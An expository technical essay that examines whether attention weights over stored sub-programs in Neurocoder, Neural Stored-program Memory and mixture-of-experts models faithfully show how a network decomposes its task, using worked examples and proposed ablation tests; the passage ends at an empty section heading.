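# Can Attention Over Stored Sub-Programs Be Read as a Decomposition of the Task?

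## Networks that store sub-programs, and what it would mean to read them

A neural network uses adjustable weights to turn lists of numbers into other lists of numbers. Training sets the weights so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. Most networks apply the same weights to every input, but some keep a bank of learned components and choose or blend a few of them for each input. A component may be a vector, a matrix or a small network. Researchers call these components modules, experts or programs. Here, "sub-program" means any of them. A routing weight is a number that sets how much a component contributes to processing a given input.

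Routing weights are easy to record and plot, and they often form patterns. For example, a network that classifies handwritten digits might rely on one component for 3s and 8s and on another for 1s and 7s. Such a pattern may sometimes show how the network has broken up its task, but we need to know how the routing works to understand what would justify that interpretation.

### Routing by query and key

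A weight matrix $W$ is a table of numbers that turns an input vector $x$ into an output vector $Wx$. Each entry of $Wx$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $x$. A network layer usually applies such a matrix and then a simple nonlinear function. Changing the matrix changes what the layer computes, so some researchers call the matrix the layer's program.

To select among stored components, many designs use attention. Each component has a key, a vector that serves as its address, and another part of the network computes a query from the current input. The network scores every key against the query, often by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. A function called softmax then converts the scores $s_i$ into positive weights that sum to 1:

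$$w_i = \frac{e^{\beta s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta s_j}}$$

The factor $\beta$ controls how sharp the attention weights are. Two keys that score 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27 when $\beta = 1$, and about 0.993 and 0.007 when $\beta = 5$. The match between query and keys is the same, so a routing pattern that looks decisive may be due as much to the scale factor as to the match.

Soft routing uses every component in proportion to its weight. Top-k routing uses only the $k$ components with the highest scores, which saves computation. In their survey *Modular Deep Learning*, Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023) note that soft routing is easy to train with ordinary gradient descent but very inefficient, because it runs every component. Activating only a subset makes training harder, but they say it also makes it easier for components to specialize.

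Some designs take a weighted sum of the chosen components' outputs, while others take a weighted sum of their parameters and run the combined component once. The two methods give the same result for plain matrices, since $(\sum_i w_i W_i)x = \sum_i w_i (W_i x)$, but they differ once each component contains a nonlinear step.

### Splitting a matrix into singular vectors

The stored pieces need not be whole matrices. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of simple ones:

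$$W = \sum_n \sigma_n u_n v_n^\top$$

Each $v_n$ is an input direction, $u_n$ is the output direction paired with it, and the singular value $\sigma_n$ is the strength of the connection. The input directions stand at right angles to one another, and so do the output directions. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 3 \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} + 1 \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

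The matrix maps $(1, 1)$ to $(3, 3)$, which is three times as long and in the same direction, and $(1, -1)$ to $(-1, 1)$, which is the same length but reversed. These are the two pairs of singular vectors (scaled here to avoid square roots), with singular values 3 and 1. Every other input is a mixture of these two inputs. For example, $(1, 0)$ is half of $(1, 1)$ plus half of $(1, -1)$, so its output, $(1, 2)$, is half of $(3, 3)$ plus half of $(-1, 1)$. Dropping the weaker piece leaves a cruder matrix with 1.5 in every position. This is a low-rank approximation, and it can save a lot of storage for large matrices.

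The decomposition exists for every matrix, including one filled with random numbers. Its existence is therefore no evidence that the pieces mean anything.

### From competing experts to stored programs

The idea of splitting a task among parts of a network, with another part allocating the work, is older than attention. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues trained several small expert networks together with a gating network, whose softmax outputs set the probability of using each expert on a given case. How the experts divided the cases depended heavily on the training error. If the error compares the target with a blend of all the outputs, each expert must cancel the error left by the others, and many experts end up active on every case. Jacobs and colleagues instead compared each expert's output with the whole target. This makes the experts compete,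 and the system tends to devote a single expert to each case.

Their test was to tell apart four vowels, spoken by 75 people, from two acoustic measurements. The vowels form two overlapping pairs, and the experts divided the task by pair. In one run, one expert learned to separate [i] from [I] (as in "heed" and "hid"), while two others shared the slightly curved boundary between [a] and [æ]. This is a very clean case of learned task decomposition, partly because each expert could draw only a straight boundary. Still, in every run with four or eight experts, all but two or three ended up with routing weights of effectively zero. This is an early example of collapse, in which some components are hardly ever used while others take over the work. The division was also unnecessary for accuracy, since ordinary undivided networks reached the same 90% on new speakers, though they needed about twice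 as many passes through the training data.

The task alone does not determine how the experts divide it. Nowlan and Hinton (1990), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, tested the same architecture on vowel recognition and found that the type of decomposition depended strongly on the gating network's input.

Attention over a memory came from a different line of work. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) attached an external memory to a network so that it could learn procedures such as copying and sorting. The memory is a matrix whose rows are slots. The network reads a weighted sum of all the rows, and can compute the weights by cosine similarity and softmax as described above. Because these operations are differentiable, gradient descent can train the whole machine. The slots hold only data, while the program that manipulates the data is stored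 in the network's own weights, which are fixed once training ends.

Le, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Neural Stored-program Memory*, put programs into the slots as well. Each slot of their second memory pairs a key with a complete weight matrix, flattened into a vector. At every time step the network computes a query and a sharpness $\beta$, turns the cosine similarities between the query and the keys into softmax weights, and sums the stored matrices using these weights. It reshapes the sum into a working matrix that controls reading from and writing to the data memory. The stored matrices change slowly, through training, while the mixture can change at every step.

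The arrangement has a characteristic failure called program collapse. If the keys drift close together, every query matches them all about equally, and the working matrix becomes the same even blend whatever the input. Every program still stays in use, unlike the idle vowel experts. Le and colleagues, who named the failure, counter it with a training penalty on the similarity between keys.

The model with two stored programs did better than a Neural Turing Machine on most of Le and colleagues' algorithmic tasks. On associative recall (given one item of a list, return the next), its average error on longer sequences was 1.35 bits, compared with 7.66 for the Neural Turing Machine. Le and colleagues then plotted the routing weights over time. When the task was to copy a sequence several times, one program dominated the read head during input, when there is nothing to read. The other did most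 of the sequential reading during output, with some help from the first whenever the head had to return to the start. Le and colleagues therefore describe the two programs in terms of encoding and decoding.

That description may be correct, but their experiments do not settle it. When they replaced the learned routing with a fixed, even mixture, performance dropped, so it matters that the mixture can change. But they did not remove one program to see whether encoding or decoding failed. Their plots of the ordinary Neural Turing Machine's internal state also show clusters for phases such as encoding and decoding, though less clearly separated, and that machine has no stored programs. The routing weights might simply track a distinction that the rest of the network already makes.

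Storing whole matrices takes a lot of memory, since one program can run to millions of numbers. In *Neurocoder*, Le and Venkatesh (2020) therefore stored singular vectors and singular values in the slots, and their network assembles a matrix from these for each input. This makes the stored pieces much smaller and the idea of reading them more attractive. Le and Venkatesh compare the pieces to Lego bricks and the keys to the names of computer programs. In the conference version (Le and Venkatesh, 2022), they claim that the network can "reuse simple programs to build complex ones".

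Today the main home of learned routing is the mixture-of-experts language model. Such a model processes text as tokens (words or fragments of words), and in its expert layers a router picks a few experts for each token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives the layer's output as

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} w_i\, E_i(h)$$

where $h$ is the token's internal representation, $T$ is the set of the $k$ experts that the router scores highest for that token, $E_i$ is an expert and $w_i$ is its routing weight. The motive is economy. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), this is the main way production systems separate the capacity of a model from the cost of running it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, activates 16 of 896 experts, as 杨 (2026) reported in *月之暗面开源 Kimi K3 模型，2.8 万亿参数*.

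The choice of experts also changes often. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tracked the active experts in three open models, including gpt-oss-120b, which uses 4 of 128 experts at a time, and found that the set changed at nearly every token. The choices therefore do not form long, labelled phases like those in the copying task.

### Three claims that run together

People who describe such a network as "modular" may mean any of three things:

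- **Structural modularity:** the network consists of separate parts.
- **Specialization:** the parts do different, identifiable jobs.
- **Legible routing:** a person can name those jobs from the routing weights.

The term "modularity" makes it easy to infer each of these claims from the one before. Pfeiffer and colleagues define it as a correspondence between a system's components and the functions they perform, so the definition already includes specialization. A network with slots or experts is structurally modular by design, but the other two claims need evidence.

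A toy network with two modules takes a number $x$ and a flag as input. The right answer is $2x$ under flag A and $-x$ under flag B. Each module multiplies $x$ by one learned constant, and a router blends the two outputs with weights that sum to 1.

Suppose training settles on the constants 5 and −4. Under flag A the router gives module 1 a weight of 2/3 and module 2 a weight of 1/3, and the output is $(10/3 - 4/3)x = 2x$. Under flag B the weights swap, and the output is $(5/3 - 8/3)x = -x$. The network is always correct, but every answer depends on both modules, since module 1 multiplies by 5 and module 2 by −4. A plot of the routing weights would wrongly suggest that module 1 does the doubling and module 2 changes the sign. Deleting module 1 changes the answer under flag B from $-x$ to about $-2.7x$, even though module 2 looked responsible for that answer. The network has structural modularity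 and task-dependent routing, but its modules are not specialized.

Suppose training settles on the constants 2 and −1, and the router sends flag A entirely to module 1 and flag B entirely to module 2. The modules have specialized, but the routing weights show only when each module runs, not what it computes. If flag A comes with positive numbers and flag B with negative ones in the inputs somebody inspects, the plot fits "the module for positive numbers" as well as it fits "the module that doubles". The plot would look the same if the modules tripled and halved their inputs instead. To find out what module 1 does, one has to look at its constant or give it a number and check the output.

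Labels for real experts raise the same difficulty. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) labels one expert in the language model OLMoE "LaTeX mathematical commands and syntax within technical and scientific notation". This identifies a kind of text but doesn't specify what the expert does to the text's representation.

### Plausible and faithful readings

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of an interpretation. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reaches its output. An interpretation can have either quality without the other. In the toy network with constants 5 and −4, the false reading "module 1 doubles and module 2 changes the sign" is plausible and agrees with every routing weight.

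A faithful reading of a routing pattern describes the network's inner workings and correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the parts it describes. The false reading predicts that answers under flag B will stay correct without module 1, but they come out about 2.7 times too large.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people can judge only whether an interpretation looks right. They also reject tests against human-provided correct answers, because these measure what the model ought to do. By this reasoning, comparing a routing pattern with the way a person would divide the task does not test its faithfulness, however close the match. They also do not accept that an interpretation is faithful just because the model's design is called "inherently interpretable". Attention was once described that way, and later work cast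 doubt on the description. Those disputes concerned attention over input words, not stored modules, but the faithfulness of routing weights needs testing just as much.

They also warn against judging an interpretation as either faithful or unfaithful. Every interpretation simplifies, so some input will always contradict it. They propose asking how faithful an interpretation is, and for which tasks and inputs. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers can assess it only through indirect tests whose conclusions vary with the task and the model.

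Two such tests suit stored sub-programs. The first is ablation, which means removing a component, or replacing it with something neutral, and measuring what the network can no longer do. If the network can still do a module's supposed job without that module, either the reading is wrong or another part of the network can do the same job.

Probing means training a small separate model, the probe, to predict a property of the input or the task from the network's internal state. A successful probe shows that the state contains this information, but the network may not use it.

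## How attention builds a weight matrix from stored singular vectors

Neurocoder replaces a layer's fixed weight matrix with a new one that it assembles for each input. Le and Venkatesh call the network that performs the task the Main Network. They add a Program Memory, which stores vectors, and a Program Controller, which sets how much of each vector goes into the matrix. In their simplest experiment, the Main Network is a single layer that classifies handwritten digits, so the assembled matrix does all the classifying.

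The Program Memory has three tables, $M_U$, $M_V$ and $M_S$, with $N$ slots each. For a layer with $d_{in}$ inputs and $d_{out}$ outputs, a slot of $M_U$ holds $d_{in}$ numbers, a slot of $M_V$ holds $d_{out}$ numbers, and a slot of $M_S$ holds one. The digit classifier has 200 inputs (a fixed random projection shrinks each image to that size) and 10 outputs, one per digit. Five slots in each table hold $5 \times (200 + 10 + 1) = 1{,}055$ numbers in total, whereas five full weight matrices would need 10,000.

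From these tables the network builds the active program:

$$P = \sum_{n=1}^{r} \sigma_n u_n v_n^\top$$

This has the form of a singular value decomposition, but the convention differs from the one in the previous section. Le and Venkatesh write the input as a row vector on the left of the matrix, so the $u_n$ are now the input directions and the $v_n$ the output directions. Without any residual program, the output is

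$$y = xP = \sum_{n=1}^{r} \sigma_n (x \cdot u_n)\, v_n^\top$$

The dot product $x \cdot u_n$ is large when the input resembles $u_n$. Component $n$ adds $v_n$ to the output, scaled by this dot product and by $\sigma_n$. Attention to $M_U$ therefore determines which input patterns a component responds to, but not what the component adds to the output.

Training sets the contents of the slots, which then stay fixed, so anything that changes from one input to the next has to come from the controller. In *Program Memory* (2022), an online explanation of the design, Le compares the trained memory to read-only memory in a computer and lists the meaning of the stored programs as an open problem.

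### Queries in one step or several

The controller is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a hidden state $h$ from one step to the next. At reading step $j$ it computes

$$\xi_j,\ h_j = f_\theta(x, h_{j-1}), \qquad h_0 = 0$$

The control signals $\xi_j$ include $H$ queries for each table, along with gates used later. Each set of queries, one per table, yields one component, so $J$ steps give $r = J \times H$ components.

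The controller receives the same $x$ at every step, so the steps do not follow a sequence in the data. Only the controller's hidden state changes. Under the formula, the controller never receives the retrieved vectors, so the query at step 2 does not depend on what step 1 retrieved. Five reading steps build one matrix, and the layer multiplies $x$ by it only once, after the last step.

In the single-step version, $J = 1$ and the controller emits all its queries at once. Le and Venkatesh argue that this can lead to program collapse, and that emitting the queries one at a time keeps them distinct. The equations allow distinct queries but don't guarantee them, since two different hidden states can produce the same query.

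The two versions also differ in more than the number of steps. For a task of predicting points on a curve that changes shape, Le and Venkatesh list these settings:

| Setting | Single-step | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|
| Reading steps, $J$ | 1 | 5 |
| Queries per table and step, $H$ | 15 | 1 |
| Components, $r$ | 15 | 5 |
| Slots per table, $N$ | 10 | 20 |
| Least-used slots favoured, $L$ | 0 | 2 |
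| Hidden units in the Main Network | 16 | 8 |

The 2020 version by Le and Venkatesh gives $L = 2$ for both. Any of these settings may be the cause if the two versions produce different attention maps.

### Matching queries with keys

A second small network computes a key for each slot from the slot's contents. In the 2022 implementation it takes the $i$-th rows of $M_U$, $M_V$ and $M_S$ joined together and outputs three keys, one for each table. Writing $q$ for a query and $k_i$ for the key of slot $i$, the content weight of that slot is

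$$c_i = \frac{e^{\cos(q,\,k_i)}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} e^{\cos(q,\,k_l)}}$$

The analogy between keys and program names is weaker than it sounds, because a programmer chooses a name to describe a function, while training adjusts the key network only to reduce the error on the task. The keys are also very short. In the digit classifier, each key has two numbers, and because cosine similarity ignores magnitude, only the key's angle in the plane affects how well it matches.

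This restricts the patterns that can appear. If the keys of two slots lie 10 degrees apart, their cosines with any query differ by at most 0.174, so neither slot can get more than $e^{0.174} \approx 1.19$ times the weight of the other. The two slots will seem to work together on every image, whatever they contain. More generally, a single number (the angle of the query) determines the content weights of all the slots in a table.

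Neurocoder's printed formula also lacks the sharpness factor $\beta$ that Graves and colleagues and Le and colleagues use. Cosines run from −1 to 1, so the best-matching slot can get at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of the worst. Its content weight can never exceed

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + N - 1}$$

which is 0.65 for 5 slots, 0.45 for 10, 0.28 for 20 and 0.20 for 30.

This limit applies to softmax in general. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that if the scores of $n$ items differ by at most $\delta$, softmax without a sharpness factor gives no item a weight above $e^\delta / n$. When they ran the language model Gemma 2B on a file of about 4,000 tokens, $\delta$ averaged 5.7 across attention heads. That allows the largest weight to be about 300 times the smallest, compared with 7.4 times in Neurocoder.

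If Neurocoder's code follows the printed formula, matching by content can only change the proportions in a blend of all the slots, not select a single slot. The brightest cell in a column of 30 may represent a fifth of the mixture, with the other 29 slots supplying the rest.

### The least-used rule

Neurocoder then adjusts the content weights to favour slots that it has used little. Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016), in *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, had used a rule of this kind for writing: their network put new information into the least-used slot or the one it had read last. Neurocoder applies the idea to reading. For each head it records the largest weight that slot $i$ has had so far:

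$$m_{i,j} = \max_{j' \le j} w_{i,j'}$$

It then takes the $L$ slots with the smallest usage and gives them a bonus, which is larger the less the network has used them:

$$l_{i,j} = \begin{cases} \max_k m_{k,j} - m_{i,j} & \text{if slot } i \text{ is among the } L \text{ least used} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A gate mixes the two terms. The controller emits a number $g$, which the sigmoid function squeezes into a value $s$ between 0 and 1, and the final weight is

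$$w_{i,j} = s\,c_{i,j} + (1 - s)\,l_{i,j}$$

As written, these formulas are circular because usage at step $j$ includes the weight at step $j$, which depends on usage. A working version presumably uses the usage record from earlier steps, as Santoro and colleagues do.

Take a table with two slots, and suppose the weights at step 1 are 0.7 and 0.3. At step 2 the controller issues exactly the same query, so the content weights are 0.7 and 0.3 again. With $L = 1$, slot 2 gets a bonus of $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. If $s = 0.5$, the final weights are

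$$w_1 = 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35, \qquad w_2 = 0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.35$$

The usage rule alone removed the preference for slot 1, since the input and the query are unchanged. Someone looking at the map might wrongly conclude that the second component serves a different purpose.

The weights also add up to 0.7 instead of 1. Content weights sum to 1 but the bonuses need not, so the total is $s + (1-s)\sum_i l_i$. (The formula also gives the gate a slot index, and if the gates do vary by slot, the total is even less predictable.) Graves and colleagues avoided this by requiring each weighting to sum to 1 and using their gate to mix two such weightings. In Neurocoder, a smaller total shortens the retrieved vector, which weakens the component. A plot that rescales each column would hide this, so checking the sums is useful before comparing colours.

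The record covers the successive reads for a single input, one head at a time, so it pushes the components of one matrix apart but has no direct effect on whether two inputs get different matrices. In the first part of *Program Memory* (2022), Le calls it "perseveration" when the input changes but the program does not. If the record starts empty, the single-step version has no earlier reads to compare, so the rule only shrinks all the weights by $s$.

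When Le and Venkatesh removed the rule from the multi-step version in the curve-prediction task, performance fell, so the rule helps the network learn, at least in that case. Some of the variety in the network's attention could still come from the rule and match nothing in the task.

### Why the parts are not singular vectors

With the weights in hand, the network reads each vector as a weighted sum of slots:

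$$u_n = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w^u_{i,n} M_U(i), \qquad v_n = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w^v_{i,n} M_V(i)$$

Suppose the slots $a$ and $b$ are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and stand at right angles. Let one read mix them 0.7 to 0.3 and another 0.3 to 0.7. Then

$$u_1 \cdot u_2 = 0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$$

and each vector has squared length $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. Their cosine is $0.42 / 0.58 \approx 0.72$, an angle of about 44 degrees. The stored vectors meet the requirement for singular vectors but the retrieved ones don't.

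Softmax weights are always positive, so two content-based reads of orthonormal slots always overlap to some extent. Softer blends and larger tables increase the overlap. Even if two queries could each single out a different slot among 30 as sharply as the formula allows, the retrieved vectors would still have a cosine of 0.51.

The slots themselves may not be orthonormal either. Le and Venkatesh encourage it with a penalty in the training loss:

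$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{task} + a\,\mathcal{L}_o, \qquad \mathcal{L}_o = \left\| M_U M_U^\top - I + M_V M_V^\top - I \right\|_2$$

The entries of $M_U M_U^\top$ are the dot products between slots, and the identity matrix $I$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so $M_U M_U^\top - I$ is zero when the slots of $M_U$ are orthonormal. The factor $a$, which is 0.1 in some experiments and 10 in others, weights the penalty against the task error, so training can leave some penalty if that makes the task error smaller. The penalty as printed also adds the errors of the two tables before measuring their size, so the errors can cancel. If two slots of $M_U$ have a dot product of 0.5 and the corresponding slots of $M_V$ have −0.5, that pair adds nothing to the penalty.

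In some models, the stored vectors can't all be orthogonal because there are more of them than dimensions. One version of the digit classifier has 30 slots, but its $M_V$ vectors have 10 numbers each, so at most 10 can be mutually orthogonal. The multi-step model for curve prediction has 20 slots in $M_U$ for a layer with 8 inputs.

The singular values come from $M_S$ by a different formula. Le and Venkatesh want them positive and in decreasing order, as in a true decomposition, so they build them up from the last component to the first:

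$$\sigma_r = \text{softplus}(z_r), \qquad \sigma_n = \sigma_{n+1} + \text{softplus}(z_n) \quad \text{for } n < r$$

Here $z_n$ is the weighted sum of the slots of $M_S$ for component $n$, and $\text{softplus}(z) = \ln(1 + e^z)$ turns any number into a positive one. If five reads all return the same $z$, with a softplus of 1, the singular values are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Whatever the controller reads first gets the largest $\sigma$, so the ranking comes entirely from the reading order, whereas in a true decomposition it reflects how strong each direction is in the matrix.

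The singular values also depend on one another. If the softplus of the last read rises from 1 to 3, the singular values become 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, so all five components get stronger even though attention changed for only one. To explain the strength of the first component, one therefore needs the attention to $M_S$ for every component.

### One input worked through

A network with two inputs, two outputs and two slots per table is small enough to follow by hand. It reads in two steps with one head ($J = 2$, $H = 1$), and its gates are fully open ($s = 1$), so only the content weights matter. The input is $x = (2, 1)$.

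Let the keys for $M_U$ be $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and suppose the controller turns $x$ into the query $(0.99, 0.14)$ at step 1. The cosines with the two keys are about 0.99 and 0.14, and softmax gives

$$\frac{e^{0.99}}{e^{0.99} + e^{0.14}} \approx 0.70, \qquad \frac{e^{0.14}}{e^{0.99} + e^{0.14}} \approx 0.30$$

At step 2 the query is $(0.14, 0.99)$ and the weights are 0.30 and 0.70. The slots of $M_U$ contain $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so the reads return $u_1 = (0.7, 0.3)$ and $u_2 = (0.3, 0.7)$. Let $M_V$ have the same contents and get the same weights, so $v_1 = u_1$ and $v_2 = u_2$.

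Both slots of $M_S$ contain 0.54. Any blend of them is 0.54 too, and its softplus is 1.00. This makes $\sigma_2 = 1$ and $\sigma_1 = 1 + 1 = 2$. The active program is

$$P = 2 \begin{pmatrix} 0.49 & 0.21 \\ 0.21 & 0.09 \end{pmatrix} + 1 \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 0.21 \\ 0.21 & 0.49 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.07 & 0.63 \\ 0.63 & 0.67 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the output is

$$y = xP = (2 \times 1.07 + 0.63,\ \ 2 \times 0.63 + 0.67) = (2.77,\ 1.93)$$

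If the two outputs are scores for classes A and B, the network chooses A.

The true singular values of $P$ are 1.53 and 0.21, not 2 and 1, and its input directions are about $(0.81, 0.59)$ and $(-0.59, 0.81)$. The second, weaker direction is a contrast between the two inputs, and neither $u_1$ nor $u_2$ resembles it. Treating the retrieved parts as this layer's singular vectors would therefore give the wrong directions and the wrong relative strengths.

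$P$ still works as a weight matrix, but this weakens the claim that its parts are natural units. A matrix with distinct, nonzero singular values has only one singular value decomposition, apart from matching changes of sign, but it can be written as a sum of overlapping pieces like these in infinitely many ways. Two networks could therefore compute exactly the same function from different slots with different attention weights.

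If the attention to $M_U$ and $M_S$ stays the same but the weights on $M_V$ are swapped, so that $v_1 = (0.3, 0.7)$ and $v_2 = (0.7, 0.3)$, the columns of $P$ change places, the output becomes $(1.93, 2.77)$, and the network chooses B. A map of attention to $M_U$ would be identical in the two cases, because each table has its own queries and keys. A slot of $M_U$ is therefore not tied to a particular slot of $M_V$. With ten slots per table, and reads that each picked a single slot, there would be 1,000 possible components.

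Two more recent designs keep the halves together. Sarafyazd (2026), in *The Von–Neumann State–Space Transformer for Neural Decoding*, assembles a matrix for each time step of a brain recording as

$$W = W_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k U_k V_k^\top$$

where $W_0$ is a shared base matrix and each $U_k V_k^\top$ is a stored low-rank piece with its own coefficient $c_k$ between −1 and 1. Setting $c_k$ to zero removes exactly that piece from the matrix. In *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (2026), each stored piece likewise pairs one input vector with one output vector under a single coefficient. The same coefficients also have to reconstruct the layer's input, which ties them to what the input contains. Neither arrangement ensures that a piece has a job that a person could name, but it is at least clear which piece each number controls. Neurocoder gives up that clarity in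 exchange for many more combinations from the same storage.

### The residual program

Neurocoder can also have a fixed matrix of its own. The few components of $P$ may be too crude for a hard task, so Le and Venkatesh optionally add a residual program $R$, an ordinary learned matrix that is the same for every input. The full formula for the layer is

$$W = P + \rho\,\sigma_r R, \qquad y = xW$$

where $\rho$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that a further small network computes from $x$, and $\sigma_r$ is the smallest of the singular values. Le and Venkatesh describe $R$ as the sum of the remaining, less important components, and they keep its multiplier below $\sigma_r$ for that reason. But the formula limits only the multiplier. The entries of $R$ can be as large as training makes them.

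In the worked example $\sigma_r = 1$. Take $\rho = 0.5$ and

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then $xR = (-1, 1)$, and the output changes from $(2.77, 1.93)$ to $(2.27, 2.43)$. The network now chooses B instead of A, although its attention to each of the three tables has not changed.

Le and Venkatesh leave $R$ out of the digit classifier, the curve-prediction task and the experiments where a network learns several tasks in succession. They include it when classifying CIFAR photographs. In those models, even a complete record of attention to $M_U$, $M_V$ and $M_S$ omits part of the matrix that produces the answer.

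## What the attention maps show and what they leave out

Le and Venkatesh published attention patterns for three tasks: classifying handwritten digits, predicting points on a curve, and learning to classify photographs in stages. They take the patterns as signs that Neurocoder breaks a task into parts. The patterns vary with the input, but each has other possible explanations.

### Digits

For the digits, Le and Venkatesh print images beside heatmaps of attention to $M_U$. Each column of a heatmap is one component of the active program, each row is a slot, and the colour shows the attention weight. The single-step version has 30 slots, but its columns show only two patterns, which Le and Venkatesh arrange into a decision tree. The multi-step version has 10 slots and shows many patterns.

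Some of this variety is between the columns of a single heatmap, and the least-used rule produces that kind by design. Only differences between digits could reflect the task, and the rule can exaggerate those too. Suppose there are three slots, and at step 1 image A gets the weights 0.600, 0.201 and 0.199, while image B gets 0.600, 0.199 and 0.201. At step 2 the content weights stay the same and the gate $s$ is 0.5. For image A, slot 3 was used least, so it receives the bonus and the weights become about 0.30, 0.10 and 0.30. For image B, slot 2 receives the bonus and the weights become about 0.30, 0.30 and 0.10. A difference of 0.002 between the images has grown to about 0.2, and the two heatmaps now look quite different.

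A simple check, which Le and Venkatesh do not report, is whether two images of a 3 get more similar heatmaps than a 3 and an 8.

The Neurocoder paper reports that its network beats a plain linear classifier by up to 5% with slightly fewer parameters (about 7,300 against 7,800), and credits the low-rank program for this result. But Neurocoder's matrix changes with the image, which makes the whole system nonlinear. That nonlinearity could explain the gain even if no slot has a distinct function.

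### Curves made of several polynomials

The curve task comes closer to a test of decomposition because each curve has known parts. Each sequence runs from $x = -5$ to $x = 5$, and Le and Venkatesh divide this range into equal pieces. Each piece follows its own random polynomial, with a degree between 2 and 10 and coefficients between −1 and 1. At every step the network receives the current $x$ and the previous $y$, and must predict the current $y$. The Main Network is a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, and Neurocoder supplies only its output layer.

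Le and Venkatesh plot one sequence for each version. In the multi-step version, attention stays much the same within a piece and changes at the boundaries. In the single-step version, it changes only where $y$ changes sharply. They conclude that only the multi-step version learned the structure of the data.

The 2020 version by Le and Venkatesh adds that both networks "predict well". If so, a network can do the task without attention that follows the boundaries, at least in this component. The 2022 version drops the remark and says that the single-step network did worse because it missed the structure. Both Neurocoder networks learned much faster than the competing methods. The single-step network's GRU has twice as many hidden units, so it may hold more of the information about the current piece.

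The plots also show only the first component's attention to $M_U$, which is a very small part of either network. The multi-step network has five components and three tables, so the plots show one of its 15 sets of attention weights. The single-step network has 15 components, so they show one of 45, and any of the other 44 might follow the boundaries.

Le and Venkatesh suggest that the least-used rule makes attention more varied over time, and they say the worse results without the rule confirm this. But that experiment measured prediction error. Without an attention map from the network that lacks the rule, it does not show how removing the rule affected attention.

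### Polynomial or position?

If every curve has four pieces, the boundaries fall at $x = -2.5$, 0 and 2.5 in every sequence, while the polynomials are new each time. The boundaries' positions are therefore the easiest thing about the pieces to learn, and $x$ is one of the network's inputs. A controller that used no information about the polynomials and just switched patterns at these three values would produce a map that fits the boundaries perfectly.

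The network may also benefit from treating different positions differently. With a coefficient of 1, the term $x^{10}$ is about 9.8 million at $x = 5$ and 1,024 at $x = 2$, and it is below 1 between −1 and 1. Le and Venkatesh don't mention rescaling the curves. Without rescaling, the outer pieces usually contain far larger values than the middle ones, so a different output matrix for each region would be useful whatever the polynomials were.

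Jumps in $y$ are another possible cause. Neighbouring polynomials rarely meet at the boundary, so $y$ usually jumps there, and attention might change in response to the jump regardless of which polynomial comes next.

Four kinds of test sequence would help to separate these explanations:

| Test sequence | If attention follows the polynomial | If it follows position | If it follows jumps in $y$ |
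|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries moved to −4, −1 and 3 | Changes at −4, −1 and 3 | Changes at −2.5, 0 and 2.5 | Changes at −4, −1 and 3 |
| One polynomial throughout | No change | Changes at −2.5, 0 and 2.5 | No change |
| New polynomials that join without a jump | Changes at the joins | Changes at −2.5, 0 and 2.5 | No change |
| Two polynomials in the order A, B, A, B | The pattern for A returns | The third piece gets its own pattern | Changes at each jump, with no reason for A's pattern to return |

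The simplest test is to move the boundaries. But a network trained on fixed boundaries might behave oddly when they move, so a better experiment would also train a second network on sequences with randomly placed boundaries. Position would then no longer predict where a piece ends, so if attention still changed at the boundaries, it would have to depend on the curve itself.

Even that result would not make a slot "the program for" a particular polynomial, because the coefficients can take any value between −1 and 1, so there are infinitely many polynomials and only 20 slots. At best, the slots could stand for features that many polynomials share, such as steepness.

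### Photographs learned in stages

Split CIFAR-10 divides ten classes of photographs into five tasks of two classes each, and the network learns the tasks one after another. Neural networks often get worse at earlier tasks as they learn later ones. Le and Venkatesh started with a ResNet (a deep image classifier) trained on other photographs, kept most of it fixed, and used Neurocoder in the part they continued to train. After all five tasks, accuracy was about 70%, compared with 55% for the ResNet alone.

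At 100 points during training on each task, they recorded which slot of $M_U$ had the largest attention weight. The top slot shifts clearly when a new task begins. They infer that the network finds different programs for different tasks and so preserves what it learned earlier.

The top slot may matter very little, though. This network reads 100 slots in a single step, and with that many slots the softmax limits each content weight to about 0.07. The other 99 slots together therefore supply at least 93% of every blend. The plot also shows only which slot has the largest weight, so a lead of 0.0001 looks the same as a lead of 0.05.

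Training also changes the slots, their keys and the controller, so the top slot could shift even if the finished network would treat images from all five tasks alike. One could test this by showing the finished network images from each task. If it preserves old knowledge in separate slots, then given images from the first task, it should again attend to the slots it relied on when it learned that task. Le and Venkatesh do not publish this comparison.

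### Better scores and a missing matrix

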